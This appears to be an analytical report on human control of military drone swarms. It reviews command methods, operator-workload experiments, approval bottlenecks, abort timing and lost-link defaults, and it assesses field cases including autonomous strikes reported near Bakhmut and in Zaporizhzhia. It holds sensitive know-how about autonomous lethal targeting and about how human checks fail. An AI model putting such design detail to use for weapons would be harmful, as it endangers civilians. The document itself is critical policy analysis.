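Even a low-level task such as surrounding a "red thing" requires some interpretation, because somebody has to program what counts as one. If the definition is any object of a certain colour, the drones will surround a parked fire engine as well as a burning shed. The operator therefore needs to know both the command and the definition.

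Commanding by higher-level intent is more convenient for the operator but harder to check. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". Language models have since weakened that objection, but the two researchers also pointed to the difficulty of conveying the swarm's interpretation back to its supervisors. The drones might treat "secure the perimeter" as an order to block everyone, including residents trying to leave. The operator can prevent this if the software first draws the perimeter on a map and lists who may cross it.

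In CODE, a DARPA programme for groups of unmanned aircraft, the aircraft recommended actions, and a supervisor could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data. The last option is valuable because a supervisor with doubts does not have to decide hastily. CODE's manager did not regard it as a swarm, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare it to a wolf pack, with a few sophisticated members following a common plan.

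### Perdix and the "box"

The best-known example of command by bounds is the Perdix test, in which planners had to accept a "box" instead of a flight plan for each of the 103 drones. Three F/A-18 fighters released the drones over China Lake, California, in October 2016. The drones had no leader. According to the US Department of Defense, they made decisions collectively, adjusted their formation in flight and closed up when members dropped out.

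Will Roper, who then ran the Pentagon office behind Perdix, recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* (2019) that even finding a test range was hard. Yet military aircraft were already being assigned boxes. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention missions in which a fighter searches a defined area for targets that nobody has located yet. The staff who assign the area rely on the pilot's judgement inside it. With Perdix they had to rely on software instead, so assigning a box conceded more than the term suggests.

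FlightGlobal reports that the operator ordered Perdix to run a specific mission and could predict the swarm's behaviour, although individual drones might change direction. This is some evidence that people can understand a group without following each member. But the drones were unarmed and flew over a military test range, so it mattered little which of them went where. The Department's announcement includes no measurement of the operator's performance. The test did not examine the announcement's statement that humans "will always be in the loop", which described the Pentagon's plans.

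### Four routes of influence

A command can take effect in different places. Kolling and colleagues' survey distinguishes four routes:

- **Switching the algorithm.** The operator replaces one behaviour with another, such as spreading out with gathering.
- **Changing parameters.** The robots keep the same algorithm, but the operator alters a number in it.
- **Steering chosen members.** The operator directs one or a few leaders, whose movements influence the rest.
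- **Altering the surroundings.** The operator places a real or virtual marker, and robots respond when they come near it.

Switching between stored behaviours needs little radio traffic and suits beginners, if the behaviours fit the task. Adjusting parameters is less intuitive. In a well-known model of animal groups, each member moves away from others that are very close, aligns with those a little farther off and approaches those farther still. Changing the three distances can turn a loose cluster into a rotating ring or a group that flies in parallel. An operator who wanted the group to spread slightly might get a ring instead. Kolling and colleagues found few studies of operators changing parameters during a mission.

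The effect of steering a leader depends on whether the rest of the swarm can recognise it. In experiments that the survey describes, people had better control when neighbours explicitly followed the leader's heading than when the leader only influenced their average heading. When sensor errors were large, the indirect method worked better.

Markers in the surroundings stay in place, so a robot that arrives ten minutes later also responds to them. In one simulation, operators controlled up to 50,000 robots with virtual pheromones, modelled on the scent trails of ants. An exclusion zone likewise applies to drones the operator has forgotten about.

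All four routes are meant to keep the operator's effort the same however many robots there are. That works while the swarm stays together. In complicated missions, operators usually divide it into groups with separate jobs, and five groups need about five times as much attention as one. If the groups can also interfere with each other, the operator has up to 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs to watch, and with ten groups up to 45. The number of separate jobs may therefore limit an operator sooner than the number of robots.

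### Drawing a rectangle or placing a beacon

*Human-Swarm Interaction*, a 2013 experiment by Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, compared two of these routes. Thirty-two people, mostly students, trained for 25 minutes and then completed seven five-minute missions with 50 to 200 simulated robots. In an average mission, information worth about 1,875 points appeared at random places on a map, and robots collected it by staying close to it.

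Participants with selection control drew a rectangle around some robots and gave them one of seven behaviours. Those with beacon control placed a beacon on the map, and every robot within range adopted the beacon's behaviour. The researchers also ran a simple autonomous swarm, whose robots wandered at random and stopped to collect whatever they found.

| Average with 100 robots | Selection | Beacon | Autonomous |
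|---|---|---|---|
| Score on all maps | 779 | 627 | 847 |
| Score on maps with obstacles | 719 | 590 | 695 |
| Operator's instructions per mission | 56 | 39 | – |
| Robots affected by one instruction | 10 | 30 | – |
| Changes of behaviour by individual robots | 428 | 1,027 | – |

An operator can apparently influence many robots without getting the swarm to do what they want. People with beacons influenced more robots but achieved less with them. Robots switched behaviour whenever they wandered into a beacon's range, whether or not the operator wanted them to. Among beacon users, scores tended to be lower the more robots an average instruction affected, with a correlation of −0.45.

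The random wanderers did best overall because they scored very high on the open map. Obstacles lowered their scores sharply, while people maintained much of their performance. One experienced operator, who had helped design the interface, used selection to collect 72% of the points on the open map, so some of the participants' difficulty probably came from lack of practice.

Operators can sometimes direct a swarm better by setting a goal than by selecting robots. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, Patel, Xu and Pinciroli had people direct robots that worked together to move objects. Showing the robots a goal in their surroundings worked better than commanding them individually. This seems natural for transport, where the operator cares where the object ends up and hardly at all which robot pushes it. In an attack, however, the operator may care very much which drone goes where.

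### Commands that come too early

For a while, a swarm can do better the longer its operator leaves it alone, so the operator sometimes gets a better result by waiting before giving the next command. This is called "neglect benevolence". Human-robot researchers used to assume the opposite, that a robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it.

Suppose a swarm's drones fly 10 metres apart. The operator orders them to spread to 30 metres, then wants them to settle at 20. Each second, the difference between the actual and ordered spacing shrinks by a tenth. If the operator gives the second order immediately after the first, the spacing takes 22 seconds to come within a metre of 20. If the operator waits six seconds, the spacing has already reached 19.4 metres, because the drones spread faster under the 30-metre order, and the second order only has to hold it there. If the operator waits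 30 seconds, the drones are 29 metres apart and need another 22 seconds to come within a metre of 20.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that, for a class of linear systems, delaying a command can improve a swarm's performance, and gave an algorithm that calculates the best time to send it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found in experiments on changing formation that people can learn to approximate that time.

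Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied the problem in a search task in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Twenty-one people each guided 40 simulated robots around an open 100-by-100-metre square to look for 40 hidden targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it together. Whenever the operator gave a new heading, each robot received it with a random error. The robots then averaged their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds, so the swarm needed time to remove the errors after each new order.

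Each person did the task with no delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Heading commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity is zero if a swarm has split into separate groups and rises as the robots become more closely linked. People who had to wait for the result of a command gave fewer commands, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence.

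The support is weaker than it looks, because the delayed swarms stayed together better and still found fewer targets. Their operators were seeing outdated positions. At half a metre per second, a robot was 10 metres past its position on the screen by the time an order reached it, while its colour sensor had a range of only 4 metres. The study shows more clearly that frequent commands can make a swarm less cohesive, which is a drawback only if the task needs the robots to stay close together.

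Neglect benevolence is a reason to design the stop command differently from the steering commands. An operator who has learned to let a swarm settle, which is good practice during a formation change, may hesitate out of habit during an attack, when a few seconds' delay could be fatal. The stop command should therefore be safe to use at any moment, including when the drones are halfway through changing places, and training should teach operators to give it without waiting.

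### Can people read a swarm?

An operator has to recognise what the swarm is doing to know whether a command is needed and when to give it. Kolling and colleagues' survey describes an experiment in which people judged how well a behaviour would work for robots scattered among obstacles. Average accuracy rose from 60% to 80% over 50 trials, so people learned, but they still got one answer in five wrong after practising a single type of problem.

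Displays can show operators what they need to know about a swarm. When drones average their headings, for example, an operator who sees only dots on a map may not realise that their headings still differ. Nagavalli and colleagues found that people performed better when the display made the values the robots were averaging easy to perceive.

The survey also reports that summary figures can be enough to steer a swarm in some tasks. They can mislead an operator who is judging danger, however. If five drones hover 300 metres west of a school and five hover 300 metres east of it, their average position is directly over the school, where there are no drones. If all ten then gather over the school, the average stays the same. A measure of spread would show that the drones had gathered, but only an operator who knew about the school would see why that mattered.

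### One commander in the OFFSET trials

Most of this research took place on screens with student volunteers, but teams in DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ended in 2021, took real air and ground vehicles into mock towns. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues used body sensors to estimate the workload of the person commanding the CCAST team's swarm. They concluded that one person could supervise more than 100 vehicles. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

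This was possible because the commander chose tactics and the dispatcher program assigned vehicles. If one person divided their attention equally among 100 vehicles, each would get 36 seconds an hour. Supervising that many vehicles means watching for exceptions, and the commander depends on the software to detect them.

The result is strong evidence that one person can keep a large swarm usefully busy, but weaker evidence that one person can control its use of force, because a commander can complete a mission without properly considering every decision in it. A few minutes of overload might be harmless while drones map a street, but they matter more than the calm hours around them if several requests to attack arrive during that time.

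The swarms now in combat are much smaller than OFFSET's, but their operators work under jamming and could be killed. OFFSET could not reproduce that pressure. A person who can supervise 100 vehicles in an exercise may manage far fewer at the front.

### How approval becomes a formality

When an operator has to approve every attack, their control depends partly on whether they have time to examine each proposal. Suppose ten drones each propose an attack every two minutes, and the operator needs 20 seconds to examine a proposal. Five proposals arrive each minute, but the operator can examine only three. After ten minutes, 20 are waiting, and the next one will wait almost seven minutes. By then the target may have moved. The operator could keep up by spending only 12 seconds on each proposal, but would then have to skip part of the check.

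On slower missions, supervising machines is less tiring than steering them, but Verbruggen warns that it also leads to boredom and lapses of attention. An operator who then has to take over in an emergency must first work out what state the system is in. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a self-driving car that suddenly hands a difficult situation to its driver. The driver ends up in the "moral crumple zone", which means taking the blame for the designers' mistake.

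Trust makes the problem harder to detect. Suppose a swarm proposes 200 attacks and four are wrong. An operator who approves them all without looking is right 98% of the time. An operator who catches one of the errors approves 199 attacks and is right 98.5% of the time. With so small a difference, neither a commander nor the operators themselves can tell from a good success rate that the human check has stopped working. People can also trust a machine too little. After several false alarms, an operator may dismiss a correct warning that civilians are nearby.

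An operator's screen may hide how uncertain its information is. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report from a Dutch project on drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services, points out that software has already filtered, combined, scored and ranked what operators see. A swarm adds another danger, because several drones may appear to confirm the same target when one has only copied another's label. If two drones each misidentify a vehicle 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the second drone copies the first one's label, both are wrong in 10% of cases, but the operator still sees the same two red markers.

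Longo describes how oversight rules can be reduced to prompts that the operator must confirm. The operator keeps formal responsibility but loses any practical chance to interrupt, disagree or interpret the situation differently. Longo's report, a critical literature review, does not measure how often this happens. An armed force could easily overlook the problem, because every log would record that a human had approved.

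### Making the decision a real one

One remedy is to do more of the thinking beforehand. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control. Prior control gives people time to reflect, but decisions made in real time can draw on better information. The researchers recommend settling as much as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

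In the example with ten drones, an officer and a lawyer could spend an hour before the mission deciding which buildings are off limits. The operator would then only have to check who is near the target. If this reduced the check from 20 seconds to 10, the operator could handle six proposals a minute, and the queue would disappear. The saving is real only if the earlier decisions are still valid, and they may not be if, for example, a school that was empty in the morning has become a shelter by evening.

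Designers can also make the swarm wait for the operator. They could limit it to one open proposal at a time and treat silence as a refusal. If silence counts as consent, an overloaded operator approves more attacks as they become less able to examine them. Waiting slows the swarm, and an armed force that will not accept the delay should admit that it does not intend the human check to work at the faster pace.

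There is some experimental evidence that predictive displays help operators cope with delay. In Walker and colleagues' study, displaying each robot's predicted position recovered about two thirds of the targets lost to delay, and the remaining difference from the undelayed condition could have been due to chance. But the software assumed that each robot would keep its current course and speed. A combat drone might turn to avoid fire or join a neighbour, and the display would then show the wrong position. Drawing the whole area the drone could reach would be less tidy but would show the uncertainty. A target marker could similarly show how many drones had independently identified the object and how certain each identification was.

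Most participants in an experiment by Cummings, How and colleagues did not review plans as instructed, which suggests that telling people to pay attention does not work well. Giving operators a real task, such as choosing the vehicles' goals, may work better. In their survey, Kolling and colleagues cite a study in which people did best by mixing high autonomy with direct guidance of small groups, but they warn that switching between the two might make operators lose track of the situation.

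The project behind Longo's report is developing autonomy that adapts to the operator's mental state, which sensors could estimate from signals such as brain activity. When the operator is overloaded, the system could take over routine navigation to give them time to think. But if it took over the choice of targets, human control would be weakest when the most is happening. Slowing the swarm down or holding its attacks until the operator has caught up would be safer.

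Armed forces could test whether operators check the proposals they approve by inserting false ones in exercises. Airport security services run a similar test by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If an operator approves 15 of 20 planted errors, the commander learns that the operator misses most errors, which a 98% success rate had concealed. The test would not fix the problem, but it would give designers a better basis for comparing interfaces than speed or the number of targets found.

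### Calling off an attack

An abort order has to get through before the drone strikes. Three delays use up the available time: the age of the picture on the screen, the time the person needs to recognise the problem and respond, and the time the order takes to arrive. During these delays, a drone covers a distance of

d = v × (t_picture + t_person + t_order)

where v is its speed. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second and the operator needs five seconds to respond. With the ten-second delays in Walker and colleagues' experiment, d is 20 × 25 = 500 metres. If a child runs into the road when the drone is 400 metres away, the operator cannot prevent the strike, however alert they are. With a link that takes only 0.2 seconds each way, d falls to 108 metres. Most of what remains is the person's own reaction time, which a better radio will not shorten.

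Designers could mark this distance on the operator's display to show which drones can still be called back. They could also require drones to wait just outside it for a final confirmation. Waiting would expose the drones to enemy fire, and many small fixed-wing aircraft would have to circle because they cannot hover.

The calculation assumes that the order reaches every drone, which depends on the architecture and the radio conditions. It also assumes that the drones can abort safely. A drone that breaks off its dive needs somewhere to go, and drones that abort over a crowded square should not fall on the people below.

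### What members do when contact ends

For an operator who has lost the link, control consists of what people decided earlier about that situation. Every default has a drawback:

| Default | Where it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | Unarmed searches, or an attack on one target that a person has checked | The approval may be out of date |
| Hover or circle | Short interruptions | The battery runs down and the drone is easy to hit |
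| Fly home | Longer interruptions | The enemy can follow it to the launch site |
| Land at once | Emergencies over empty ground | Someone else may find the drone and its explosives |
| Lock the warhead and keep observing | Armed searches | Jamming protects legitimate targets too |

DARPA tested the first option with the CODE aircraft in Arizona in late 2018. The aircraft began the mission in contact with a commander, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they could finish it without live human direction when communications became poor or failed. The test was an engineering success, but whether finishing a mission this way would be acceptable in war depends on what the aircraft still had to do at that point.

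Van Diggelen and colleagues compare weapons by how much room they have to interpret their orders. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it at a particular ship. An unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has far more room. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship falls between the two. Drones that lose contact on the way to a tank their operator has just examined are close to the torpedo. If they lose contact while still searching and then attack what they find, they resemble the boat, because "continue the task" leaves them to make a decision that no person has made.

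It therefore seems better to set separate defaults for flying and attacking. A drone could keep searching, stay clear of other drones and relay messages while its warhead stays locked. Soldiers who need the attack to succeed under jamming will object to the lock. They could exempt targets that a person had individually approved in the last minute or so, but exempting every object of a given type would defeat the lock's purpose.

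Designers also have to define how long a silence counts as lost contact. If a drone reacts after two seconds, ordinary radio gaps will keep interrupting its work. If it waits a minute while flying at 20 metres a second, it travels 1.2 kilometres unsupervised before it reacts. The limit could be long for searching and very short for approaching a target.

A loss of contact may affect only some members of a swarm. Suppose four of ten drones lose contact and continue towards their targets. The other six may treat them as destroyed and take over their tasks, so that two drones attack where the operator approved one. To prevent this, a drone could give up its target after the same period of silence that allows its neighbours to take over the target. A drone that regains contact should also discard its old approvals and request new ones, because the operator may have cancelled the attack in the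 meantime.

Experiments offer little guidance on how well people would manage such a situation. Walker and colleagues studied a steady delay in which every message eventually arrived, and *A review of human swarm interaction* lists degraded communications as needing more research. An operator who sees four drones vanish from the screen has to decide whether they have crashed, gone home or carried on, and the right order for the remaining six may differ in each case.

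## Cases from the field: interaction and control compared

Combat exposes a swarm to conditions that experiments cannot reproduce, but most of the people who describe the results have a stake in them, including manufacturers who want customers and governments at war that want to embarrass the enemy. Journalists often call any group of armed drones a swarm, which leaves open whether the machines coordinated with one another and whether people could anticipate the effects, limit them, intervene in time and answer for the result.

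### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a 2024 test to *New Scientist*. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which AI was to find and attack any target in a set area. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones sent later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The conclusion was that the autonomous drones had killed them.

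Nobody has established whether the ten drones communicated with one another. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls them a small swarm, and so does Castellanos-Jankiewicz, but neither describes any exchange among them. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes the interview in which Kokhanovskyy said there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video. That rules out a link to an operator, but the drones could still have divided the area by short-range radio or reacted to the sight of each other. Each could also have searched independently of the other nine.

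Two bodies are not enough to show whether the drones coordinated, but a record of what they hit might help. Suppose each of ten drones picks at random among ten equally visible targets and ignores the other drones. The chance that all ten overlook a particular target is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so on average they would miss three or four targets and hit some of the others more than once. Drones that divided the targets among themselves would miss none. But planners could get the same even spread without any communication between drones by assigning each one its own strip of ground before launch. Repeated double hits would therefore suggest that the drones did not coordinate, while an even spread would be only weak evidence that they did.

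Regardless of what the drones communicated to each other, people had given up much of their control. They limited the attack to one area and ten drones, but nobody could call the drones back or see what they were attacking. Kokhanovskyy said that "we know everything will be dead" in the area. This prediction is useful only if somebody already knows who is there, because "everything" includes a wounded soldier or one who is trying to surrender.

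It would also be hard to hold anyone accountable for the result. Small Wars Journal notes that drones without a data link may leave investigators no operator logs or video. In this test, even the drones' role in the two soldiers' deaths is inferred. The journal places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town where other weapons could have killed them.

The maker is the only source for this story. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. A Ukrainian commander cited by InternetUA says that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to show how well his drones work alone. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that he was building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only at the last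 step. But a company that wanted only publicity might have chosen a less incriminating story, and Kokhanovskyy says that his company has not repeated the trial.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is better evidence about an attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, in which Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators said they believe Russian operators programmed a small winged drone, a Molniya, to fly to a petrol station, where its software would pick the final target itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that developers had reportedly trained the system to recognise propane tanks. The drone exploded before reaching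 one, when it failed to get round a building near the station.

The investigators were able to examine several Molniyas that came down without exploding. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The Ukrainian experts say the data on the computer were unencrypted, so they could view the terrain images used for navigation and read code showing what types of object the drone would attack. Reporters photographed the computer modules in two wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed they were its products.

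The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the public case that this drone was autonomous depends partly on its resemblance to the others. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies regards the Nvidia modules as the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI. Ukrainian officials have an interest in publicising a Russian drone that kills autonomously, but wrecks that reporters can photograph are stronger evidence than a manufacturer's recollection of a test two years earlier.

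The drone belonged to a group of about six, and the Russians launched such groups in waves. None of the six transmitted radio signals, but they carried cameras, so they might still have responded to each other. However, the experts who read the code reported on target types and navigation, and neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions any rule for responding to neighbours, so the group was most likely a salvo.

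Even if the six drones did monitor each other, coordination would not explain the deaths. The drone failed to avoid a building, and nothing suggests that another drone pushed it off course. Humans could have lost control of it in the same way if it had been flying alone.

It is less clear how much control the operators lost. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they "selected a target category, not a victim", but they also selected the station. Anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city can anticipate that people nearby may die, whichever tank the software picks. The operators therefore made more of the decision than those in the Bakhmut test, who apparently chose only an area.

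Without an antenna, the operators could not intervene. A piloted drone can also crash into a building, but a pilot who sees the building coming may steer away or break off the attack. In return, dev.ua explains, the defenders could not jam the drone or take it over, because it had no radio link. Leaving out the antenna also removed the most common way for drones to communicate with each other, so in this case the design that weakened human control made machine-machine interaction less likely.

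Ukraine is testing similar autonomy in Russian-annexed Crimea, using systems that select targets independently, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister. Previously, according to Meduza, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen. Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of target interception, according to Small Wars Journal. Both the Crimea tests and the machine vision that Meduza describes are hard to reconcile with that rule.

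### Swarmer's three drones

Ukrainian units using Swarmer's software provide the clearest combat example of drones that coordinate with each other. In a typical mission, one drone scouts a route to a Russian position and two others carry bombs. SAN reports that the bombers decide between themselves which will strike and when. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* describes a night attack in which a group of three drones chose for themselves when to strike.

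According to Mezha, the bombers are large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs along a trench. One human decision to attack may therefore cover 50 bombs. Mezha also reports that a planner, a navigator and an operator do work that would otherwise take nine people. With three drones, that is still one person per drone. The saving would be much larger if the same three people could run the eight drones that other units have launched together.

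Nearly all these details, including the officer's count of more than a hundred uses, come from one article in The Wall Street Journal (2025), published on 2 September. Its sources for the use of swarms were a senior Ukrainian officer and company representatives. Cherevko, SAN, The Decoder, Mezha and Militarnyi all repeat that article, so they do not independently confirm it. A hundred uses is also a small sample for judging safety. Even if none of those missions had involved a mistaken strike, the underlying rate could still be up to 3% of missions.

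Swarmer's larger figure of 100,000 combat missions covers drones that carried its operating system "at varying degrees of autonomy", depending on what each user wanted. This description is the company's own, reproduced by Renaissance Capital, which follows share offerings. The total could include missions in which a drone flew alone under close human direction.

Swarmer has good reason to favor the word "swarm", which is part of its name. Kyiv Post reports that the company chose the ticker symbol SWMR when it filed to sell shares in the United States. Cherevko's article mentions the prospect of "dozens or even thousands" of drones, though the usual group has three. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) describes the company's vision of attack drones and wheeled grenade launchers that fight together "with minimal human interaction". This is a plan for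 future products and should not count as evidence about present missions.

Accounts of who decides what are harder to reconcile. Fink and Westlake write in their article on NATO drones that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. The Decoder reports that the operator marks an area and the drones then determine when and how to strike, "without ongoing human intervention". SAN quotes Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko: "You set the target and the drones do the rest."

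These accounts may all describe the same mission. If the operator marks a trench that reconnaissance has shown to be occupied, the operator makes the final decision about whom to attack, and the drones determine only how. If the operator marks a wider zone and the drones search it for soldiers, the drones select whom to attack. The phrase "a person authorises the strike" describes both cases, but the operator clearly controls who is killed only in the first.

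Control also depends on the delay between the operator's decision and the strike. If the bombs fall a minute after the decision, the information that justified the attack is probably still accurate. After twenty minutes, the soldiers may have left the trench, or medics may have entered it. An operator who can still cancel then has much more control than one who cannot, but it is unclear from the retellings of the *Journal* article how late a cancellation would work.

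It is reasonable to think that people keep most of their control in the ordinary three-drone mission against a known position. They choose the place, a small group of drones can do only limited damage elsewhere, and three crew members are available to watch three drones. The evidence is favourable but weak, because it comes from people who sell or use the system.

### A map in Sweden and a defensive wall in America

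*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target while relying on a human-drawn map. The drone acted alone, so this is another case of target selection without a swarm.

Whether people kept control is harder to judge. If the map confined the drone to an empty firing range with one dummy vehicle, the person who drew it had effectively chosen the target. The same kind of map drawn around a village would leave that choice, the most important one, to the software. A map can restrict where a drone attacks without letting anyone stop the attack, so the Swedish case is evidence of limits on the drone but does not establish whether anyone could have intervened.

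Lockheed Martin, the American arms company, has demonstrated a swarm that defends against other drones. According to the company, a truck-mounted launcher sent up drones that organised themselves into a defensive wall. The wall remained effective after two drones temporarily lost their connection. A single operator managed the group from a ground station.

This is a plausible case of coordination, although Lockheed Martin chose what to report. The company emphasises that the system keeps the operator's workload "to a minimum", but that doesn't show how much control the operator has. The workload may be low because the software handles routine work or because it has taken over the decision to engage. To find out which, an evaluator would have to give the swarm a last-moment order to spare one incoming drone and check whether every interceptor complied.

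Defence against drones is also an easier setting for human control than an attack on people. Interceptors aim at unmanned aircraft, so a mistaken choice will often destroy only a machine. The serious risks are that a crewed aircraft flies into the wall or that wreckage falls on people below. A commander could deal with much of this risk before launch by closing the airspace and placing the wall over open ground. A good result with interceptors would therefore not show that one person could control an equally large swarm of bombers.

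Scientific American describes a US initiative in which bombs communicate to decide which will hit which target. Their tactics are rehearsed in a simulator called Colosseum, where every weapon has a digital twin. These rehearsals can test whether the bombs divide up targets sensibly, but not whether the targets on a real list are still the right ones when the bombs arrive.

### Comparing the cases

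The table includes only cases in which both questions have at least a provisional answer.

| | People kept most of their control | People lost much of their control |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines coordinated** | Swarmer missions against known positions, according to the company and its users | |
| **Machines apparently did not coordinate** | Single drones that lock onto a target an operator has chosen | The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia |

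The Bakhmut test belongs in the right-hand column, but nobody outside the project can say in which row. The Swedish drone belongs in the bottom row and Lockheed Martin's interceptors in the top row, but the column is uncertain for both. Fedorov's remark about the tests in Crimea does not show which row they belong in.

If Kokhanovskyy revealed that his ten drones had divided up the targets by radio, the empty cell would have its first entry, a case with both interaction and loss of control. That would not show that the interaction caused the loss of control. The operators could not intervene because they had no link to any of the drones, and the drones could attack whatever they found because people had permitted it. The operators would have been just as unable to recall ten drones that did not interact.

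Interaction could still have made things worse. The other nine drones might have repeated one drone's mistake if they accepted its label for a target. Interaction could also have helped by stopping several drones from attacking the same place when one bomb was enough. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without knowing what the drones exchanged, if anything.

The empty cell is also only weak evidence that coordinating swarms stay under control, because few have been used in combat and most of those were small. A company has little reason to announce that its swarm attacked the wrong people, and at the front such a strike might leave no witnesses and no log.

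The two columns also rely on different sources. Information about Swarmer comes from the side that uses it, while the evidence from Zaporizhzhia comes from the side that the drone attacked. Armies tend to report their own successes and their enemies' crimes. This bias alone could put Swarmer in the left column and the Russian drone in the right, even if the two systems were equally controllable. Russian investigators would be the first to examine a mistaken Swarmer strike, and few people abroad would believe their findings.

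The cases support two limited conclusions. Zaporizhzhia shows that people can lose the ability to stop an attack without any apparent coordination among machines. Swarmer's missions suggest that drones can coordinate in combat while people still choose the target, though this conclusion depends on the reliability of the company and the officers who describe the missions. There are too few cases to estimate whether swarms escape control more often than single drones do.

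In both cases on the right-hand side, counting Bakhmut, the machine selected its target and had no link to a person. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that jamming reduces human control to "an illusion" when drones fly without pilot input. That argument fits these two cases better than it fits a drone that loses its signal after an operator has chosen a specific tank.

Jamming can lead designers to use more interaction between drones or less. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas, which made them immune to jamming and impossible to recall. Mezha reports that Swarmer's drones avoid interference by coordinating with each other at close range. Such a link could also relay an operator's stop order if the designers included that message.
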